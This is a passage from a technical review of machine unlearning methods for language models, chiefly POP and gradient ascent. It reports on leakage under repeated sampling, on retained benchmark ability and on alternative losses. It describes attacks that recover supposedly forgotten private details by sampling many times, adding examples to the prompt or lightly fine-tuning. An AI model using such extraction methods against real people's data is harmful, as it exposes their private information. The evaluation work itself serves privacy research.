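where $d_i$ is the $i$-th document. The factor $n-1$ cancels RMA's division by length, so longer documents score higher and the result is no longer a percentage. A model that had memorized parts of the *Harry Potter* books scored 2,560 before unlearning.

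Gradient ascent reduced that score to about $10^{-15}$, the lowest of any method Xu and colleagues tried. It also reduced the model's fluency rating from 4.02 to 1.00, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, from 46.4 to 26.9 percent, barely better than guessing. Their method reached a score of 7.45 and kept both abilities almost intact. A model that can no longer write assigns almost no probability to any sensible text, including the forget set. A score far below the threshold can therefore be a sign of damage, which RMA doesn't distinguish from successful forgetting.

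### Leaks under repeated sampling

The door code example assumed an attacker with 50 tries. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, turned this idea into a general measure. They give each sampled answer a score $S$ between 0 and 1 for how much of the forgotten information it contains, and take the expected value of the worst of $k$ samples:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\big]$$

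If each answer either leaks or doesn't, and leaks with probability $q$, this equals $1-(1-q)^k$, the same calculation as for the door code.

They tested several unlearning methods on *TOFU*, the benchmark of invented authors, with a small Llama 3.2 model. They did not test POP, but one method combined gradient ascent with ordinary next-token training on the retain set, which is the loss POP's hard-label variant uses. Another was negative preference optimization (NPO), the gentler forget loss that Lee's group later adopted. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the model revealed the true answer.

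| Model | Greedy decoding | One sample | At least one of 128 samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 34.3 | 28.8 | 88.6 |
| Retrained | 8.3 | 16.9 | 62.2 |
| Gradient ascent with ordinary retain loss | 29.5 | 26.1 | 83.5 |
| NPO | 19.0 | 20.6 | 74.5 |

The high rates in the last column partly reflect guessing. The retrained model had never seen these authors, yet it gave the right answer to 62 percent of the questions within 128 tries. Some answers, such as an author's genre, take only a few tries to guess. Leakage therefore needs a baseline, just as EL and MA do. With the retrained model as that baseline, leakage after gradient ascent with a retain loss was about a fifth of the way from the baseline to the original model's level, both under greedy decoding and with 128 samples.

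Reisizadeh and colleagues found that the methods ranked in much the same order across nearly all their settings. So greedy tests remain useful for choosing between methods, though they badly understate what a patient attacker could extract from a model treated with any one of them.

They also found that the average hid leaks on individual questions. With NPO, average leakage rose only from 19.0 percent under greedy decoding to 20.5 percent under sampling, because two opposite changes almost cancelled out. Questions that had seemed safe under greedy decoding leaked in 10.7 percent of samples, while those that had always leaked did so in only 62.4 percent.

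A leak often depends on a single token. One unlearned model was supposed to forget the price of a driving test in Northern Ireland, £45.50. After the pound sign, it gave the digit 4 an average probability of 0.18, but once it had sampled the 4, it gave each remaining token 0.64 or more. Greedy decoding doesn't choose the 4, so it doesn't produce the price. Sampling only from the most likely tokens reduces leakage for the same reason, and on *TOFU* leakage hardly grew with more samples when top-p was 0.2. A company that hosts a model can impose that limit, but anyone who has downloaded the model can ignore it.

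### Recovery with more effort

Chen and colleagues tested 19 unlearning methods, including gradient ascent with a KL penalty on the retain set (POP's loss), against attackers who do more than sample from the model. They fine-tuned a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters on news articles and on contact details from Enron emails, then unlearned a fifth of the contact details. In the first test, they asked the model for the details directly. In the second, they added some examples to the prompt, and in the third, they fine-tuned the model a little further before asking. The table shows the percentage of contact details recovered in each test.

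| Model | Direct question | Examples in the prompt | After more fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 14.5 | 29.9 | 60.6 |
| Retrained | under 0.1 | 5.0 | 13.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 54.3 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 12.2 | 31.3 | 66.1 |

The KL version leaked about as much as the original model on every test. Chen and colleagues suggest that the penalty protects the private details along with everything else. A simpler explanation is that this model had barely changed, since its score on questions about the news articles was 27.35, identical to the original's. Chen and colleagues tuned each method to preserve as much ability as possible, and with a strong enough retain term, the easiest way to do that is to forget almost nothing. POP's thresholds are meant to prevent this by continuing the updates until the forget set's scores have fallen. The result therefore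 shows the risk of using this loss without a stopping rule, but it is little evidence of how much a model unlearned with POP would leak.

Plain gradient ascent is a harder case for any threshold, because it passed the first two tests easily, but a little fine-tuning then brought back more than half of the private details. The comparison with the retrained model isn't quite even, since the fine-tuning ran longer on the gradient ascent model, but the gap is large. Chen and colleagues compared the models layer by layer and found that most methods mainly change the last layers and leave the representations in the middle layers nearly unchanged. EL, MA and RMA depend only on the model's output, so a passage can meet all three thresholds while the model still stores most of what an attacker needs to recover it.

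## How much ability the model keeps after unlearning

Lee and colleagues tested each model's general ability before and after unlearning, because a badly damaged model can also meet the forgetting thresholds. POP preserved this ability much better than gradient ascent did in one family of models, but only slightly better in the other.

### Unlearning 32 passages at once

Lee and colleagues tested OPT and GPT-Neo, two families of open models, each at 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. They took the target sequences from the Training Data Extraction Challenge, as Jang and colleagues did. Each run unlearned 32 sequences together (batch unlearning) until they met all three thresholds, and this was repeated with five different draws. At every update, POP and its hard-label variant also trained the model on 32 retain sequences from the Pile, weighting the two losses equally.

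Nine benchmarks measure accuracy. Winogrande and COPA test common sense, and HellaSwag and Lambada test whether the model can tell how a passage continues. The other five (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, PIQA, MathQA and PubMedQA) cover science, everyday physics and mathematics. Four more benchmarks, scored by F1, test dialogue, including small talk, sympathetic replies and conversations that draw on Wikipedia or web searches. Each table cell gives average accuracy, then average F1, in percent.

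| Model | Original | Gradient ascent | Hard-label variant | POP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT 125M | 42.6 / 10.8 | 32.9 / 1.9 | 37.0 / 4.1 | 43.3 / 9.2 |
| OPT 1.3B | 51.5 / 13.3 | 36.2 / 1.8 | 42.4 / 5.5 | 50.4 / 12.3 |
| OPT 2.7B | 53.8 / 13.7 | 37.0 / 1.2 | 42.1 / 7.0 | 52.2 / 13.3 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 43.5 / 10.0 | 40.8 / 8.0 | 42.9 / 10.0 | 43.0 / 10.4 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 49.7 / 12.3 | 49.2 / 11.5 | 48.3 / 12.1 | 49.5 / 12.1 |
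| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 52.2 / 12.3 | 51.9 / 12.3 | 51.8 / 12.2 | 52.3 / 12.3 |

On the largest OPT model, gradient ascent lowered accuracy by 16.8 points and the dialogue score by more than 90 percent, while POP lowered accuracy by 1.6 points and the dialogue score by 0.4 points. POP's accuracy also varied less across the five draws, ranging from 51.9 to 52.8, compared with 34.7 to 40.1 for gradient ascent. On the largest GPT-Neo model, all three methods stayed within half a point of the original.

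POP took more passes over the forget set on OPT 2.7B, averaging 10.6 compared with 6.2, but the same number on GPT-Neo 2.7B. The extra passes matter little because unlearning took only about three hours for the larger models on workstation graphics cards.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the difference between the families comes from their training data. GPT-Neo was trained only on the Pile, which contains many duplicates, while OPT was trained on a deduplicated version along with other text. They think the duplicates may have helped GPT-Neo keep its abilities. This is a conjecture, since the two families differ in other ways and no experiment varied duplication alone.

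The result is odd because OPT had less to forget. Memorization accuracy had to fall from 70.2 to 47.7 for OPT 2.7B to meet its threshold, but from 93.4 to 55.5 for GPT-Neo 2.7B. A speculative explanation is that a model that has memorized a passage less thoroughly predicts more of it from general knowledge of language, so suppressing the passage damages that knowledge.

### What the averages hide

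The accuracy of 37.0 after gradient ascent is only about 6 points above chance. Random guessing would score about 50 percent on the three benchmarks with two options, 25 percent on the three with four, 33 percent on PubMedQA, 20 percent on MathQA and almost nothing on Lambada, which offers no options, for an average of about 31 percent. OPT 2.7B was about 23 points above that average before unlearning, 11 points above it after unlearning with the hard-label variant, and 21 points above it after POP.

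The damage is clearest on Lambada. OPT 2.7B scored 64.4 before unlearning, between 0.0 and 20.2 after gradient ascent, between 6.6 and 35.5 after the hard-label variant, and between 58.8 and 63.0 after POP.

Scores on PubMedQA, a benchmark of questions about medical research, barely reflect this damage. In the run where gradient ascent reduced the Lambada score to zero, the model still scored 56.8 on PubMedQA, down from 58.2, probably because it gave one common answer almost every time. PubMedQA also accounts for most of the apparent improvement in OPT 125M's average score after POP, from 42.6 to 43.3. The PubMedQA score rose by more than five points, while the other scores hardly changed on average.

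Gradient ascent keeps much more ability under a looser stopping rule. On OPT 2.7B, its average accuracy was 48.6 when the forget set met the EL<sub>10</sub> threshold, 39.6 when it met the MA threshold and 37.0 when it had met all three thresholds. Dialogue F1 fell from 11.8 to 3.1 and then to 1.2. But RMA, the score that Lee and colleagues added, isn't responsible for the gap between gradient ascent and POP, because POP's accuracy was already 12.8 points higher at the MA threshold.

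The single-run figures appear to contain at least one copying error. In one GPT-Neo 2.7B run, POP's final scores match those of gradient ascent in 13 of 16 columns and nearly match in the other three. Using the run's previous checkpoint instead would change POP's average accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

### Soft and hard labels in other tests

Soft labels worked clearly better than hard labels on OPT. On GPT-Neo the difference was small, and at 1.3 billion parameters the hard-label variant had lower accuracy than gradient ascent alone. Most of that drop in accuracy came from PubMedQA, where the score fell from 53.6 to 43.3.

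A later paper, *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (Cha, Cho and colleagues, 2024), used a loss of the same form as the hard-label variant's, with the same extraction data and the same 13 benchmarks. Its accuracies on the three GPT-Neo models, from smallest to largest, were 42.4, 48.4 and 51.8, close to the hard-label variant's 42.9, 48.3 and 51.8.

The advantage of soft labels is less certain. In *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025) made a Llama 2 model forget five of the invented authors in *TOFU*. They compared gradient ascent alone with gradient ascent plus either an ordinary retain loss or a KL penalty similar to POP's.

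| Method | Accuracy on other invented authors | Accuracy on real-world facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 70 | 83 |
| Gradient ascent | 23 | 32 |
| With ordinary retain loss | 68 | 67 |
| With KL penalty | 24 | 28 |

The ordinary loss preserved most of the model's knowledge, while the KL penalty barely helped. Cha and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they made the small model Phi-1.5 forget 10 percent of the *TOFU* authors. Its general ability score fell from 0.52 to 0.36 with the ordinary loss and to zero with the KL penalty. On *MUSE*, however, the KL penalty preserved more of the retain set.

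Both *TOFU* experiments trained adapters, which are small sets of added parameters, and left the original parameters fixed, whereas POP changes the whole model. The studies also differ in their stopping rules, and none of them shows which difference matters. The OPT results are good evidence for soft labels in the setting Lee and colleagues tested, but soft labels may not work better elsewhere.

### Ten groups in succession

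Lee and colleagues also tested sequential unlearning, in which the model forgets one group of text sequences after another. They used OPT 2.7B and split 320 sequences into ten groups of 32.

Gradient ascent lowered the model's average accuracy by more than 18 points, to within about five points of chance, and its average dialogue F1 ended at 0.47. Both averages reached their lowest point after only two groups had been unlearned. POP lowered accuracy by 9.6 points, to about 44.2, and F1 by 7.14 points, to about 6.6.

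The model lost about half of its dialogue score and two fifths of its accuracy above chance, so Lee and colleagues are too generous in describing this as no significant impact on performance. Unlearning the first 32 passages in the batch experiment had lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points, so the damage builds up under POP, though much more slowly than under gradient ascent.

Jang and colleagues had found that gradient ascent could make GPT-Neo models unlearn four groups of 32 sequences with almost no loss of ability. The number of sequences can't explain why OPT did worse, because OPT had collapsed after only 64. But when Tan and colleagues sent GPT-Neo repeated requests to unlearn four sequences each, it lost noticeably more ability as the requests continued, both with gradient ascent and with the other existing methods they tested.

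Lee and colleagues report that unlearning a further group sometimes changed nothing. Like Jang and colleagues, they suspect that the sequences resemble one another. If so, unlearning ten groups of unrelated personal records might do more damage.

Tan and colleagues warn that when texts are removed one after another, retain text too similar to earlier targets may partly reverse their removal. Lee and colleagues excluded the target sequences from their retain data, but a random sample from the Pile could still contain another copy of the same text, since a software licence, for example, appears in many files. Training on the soft labels would then reinforce the model's prediction of that text.

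Lee and colleagues don't address whether the frozen model that supplies the soft labels should be replaced after each deletion request. If a company always uses the first model, it has to keep a copy that still contains everything people asked it to delete. If it replaces the frozen model after each request, the soft labels will preserve any damage from earlier unlearning.

### Small models and unusual targets

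GPT-Neo dates from 2021 and OPT from 2022. The largest model in the experiments has less than a tenth as many parameters as the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3. Lee and colleagues tested only English text and left larger models to future work.

The benchmarks can't detect much loss of ability in small models. Before any unlearning, OPT 2.7B scored 23.0 on MathQA and 27.1 on ARC-Challenge, where chance is 20 and 25, so it had little ability to lose on either. The results therefore give almost no evidence about whether POP would preserve a current model's ability to do mathematics, programming or long chains of reasoning.

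The targets are also unusual. Tan and colleagues describe the extraction data as noisy web text with code snippets, metadata, web addresses and emails. Much of it, such as licence notices, is not private and is a poor substitute for personal information such as medical histories. None of the 13 benchmarks tests programming, although code is a common target and unlearning it might well damage the model's ability to program.

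### Other ways to limit the damage

Several later studies used the extraction challenge with GPT-Neo, but none of those described here included POP in its comparisons. They suggest alternatives to gradient ascent, which POP uses unchanged on the forget set.

Cha and colleagues replaced it with the inverted hinge loss. At each position this loss is

$$1 + p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \max_{v \ne x_t} p_\theta(v \mid x_{<t})$$

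Minimizing this loss pushes the true token's probability below that of the most likely other token. The loss always lies between 0 and 2, whereas the loss in gradient ascent has no limit.

The two methods also differ in how strongly they lower the true token's raw score. If the true token has probability $p$ and the most likely other token has probability $p^*$, the strength is $1-p$ for gradient ascent and $p(1-p+p^*)$ for the inverted hinge loss. For a well-memorized token with $p = 0.9$ and $p^* = 0.05$, the strengths are similar, at 0.10 and 0.135. Once $p$ has fallen to 0.01 and $p^*$ has risen to 0.6, they are 0.99 and 0.016, so gradient ascent acts most strongly on tokens that the model has already forgotten.

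Cha and colleagues combined each forget loss with ordinary training on retain text. On GPT-Neo 125M, accuracy was almost the same, at 42.4 with gradient ascent and 42.3 with the inverted hinge loss. But perplexity, which had been 17.8 before unlearning, rose to 54.2 with gradient ascent and only 18.1 with the new loss. Dialogue F1 was 5.9 and 10.3. Lee and colleagues report no perplexity for POP, so it could have a similar hidden cost. (The scores from the two studies aren't directly comparable, because Cha and colleagues continued unlearning to a much lower memorization accuracy.)

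*UNDIAL* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) applies soft labels to the forget set itself. It takes the original model's raw scores, subtracts a fixed amount from the true token's score and trains the model towards the resulting probabilities. Subtracting 3, for example, lowers a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.31. This gives training a definite end point, which gradient ascent lacks.

Their results on GPT-Neo 125M again show that accuracy is a poor measure of the damage from unlearning. They measured writing quality with MAUVE, which compares generated text with human text on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows settings that removed about half of the memorization, measured by EL<sub>3</sub>.

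| Method | EL<sub>3</sub> | Average accuracy | MAUVE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.202 | 50.3 | 0.718 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.092 | 48.9 | 0.119 |
| UNDIAL | 0.111 | 50.0 | 0.674 |

Gradient ascent lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, but the model lost most of its ability to write naturally. A stronger setting of UNDIAL made the model forget more thoroughly, reducing EL<sub>3</sub> to 0.019. It kept accuracy at 49.9, but MAUVE fell to 0.450.

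Tan and colleagues instead trained adapters to reduce the attention that the model pays to the most informative tokens in a target. They judged a token's importance by how much the model's uncertainty changed when they hid it. On GPT-Neo, this method preserved more ability than gradient ascent or the inverted hinge loss at the same EL<sub>10</sub> threshold. It worked better on *TOFU*'s clear biographies than on text with code and web addresses, because importance is harder to estimate there.

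### Whether retain data is available

POP needs both text to preserve and text to forget. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Decoupling Memories, Muting Neurons* that developers often can't store training data for years because of the cost and privacy risk. Methods that rely on the remaining training data may then be unusable.

Needing retain data is a weaker objection to POP than to methods that need the whole corpus. POP used 32 retain sequences per update, so an average run on OPT 2.7B used at most about 340. The soft labels come from the original model, so they don't require text from its training data. Ordinary public text might work as well, but Lee and colleagues tested only samples from the Pile and did not vary the amount.

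Hou and colleagues avoid the need for retain data by altering the forget passages. They replace some of the words with plausible alternatives and use a KL penalty to limit changes in the model's predictions on the altered copies, while raising the loss on the real passages. They train only a mask over the model's neurons, which identifies about 1 percent of them as specific to the targets, and then weaken those neurons' outputs. On GPT-Neo 2.7B, accuracy fell by 0.1 points. After the 1.3-billion-parameter model forgot 256 sequences at once, its accuracy was about one point below the original.

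Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Free Privacy-Preserving for LLMs via Model Inversion and Selective Unlearning*, try to do without the forget set as well. They train a second model to reconstruct text from the first model's output probabilities, and use it to generate substitutes for the private passages. Another language model marks the private details in these substitutes. Unlearning then minimizes

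$$\alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}} - \beta \mathcal{L}_{\text{priv}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{priv}}$ is the average loss on the private tokens, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}}$ is the average loss on the other tokens, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The words around a private detail thus do the job of a retain set.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia models, another open family, on ordinary text mixed with 500 private records, each repeated 10 to 100 times. Before unlearning, the 1.4-billion-parameter model reproduced the rest of a record exactly in 21.4 percent of attempts. After unlearning, it never reproduced one exactly, and its perplexity rose only from 7.02 to 7.23. When the researchers used the real records instead of substitutes, perplexity was 7.13.

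Restricting unlearning to the private tokens preserved much more of the model's ability. On the 410-million-parameter model, gradient ascent on whole passages matched the selective method's low leakage only when perplexity rose above 40,000, compared with 8.83 for the selective method. POP also raises the loss on every token of a target, including the ordinary words, and relies on the retain set to repair the damage.

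However, "data-free" overstates what Zhou and colleagues achieved. They generated the substitutes by reusing sentence templates from the private records and changing only the names and other details. Someone who had only the model would not have those templates. They also tried the method on a Pythia model to which they had added no private records, but they give only sample outputs for that test, which don't show how much private text the model had memorized or lost.
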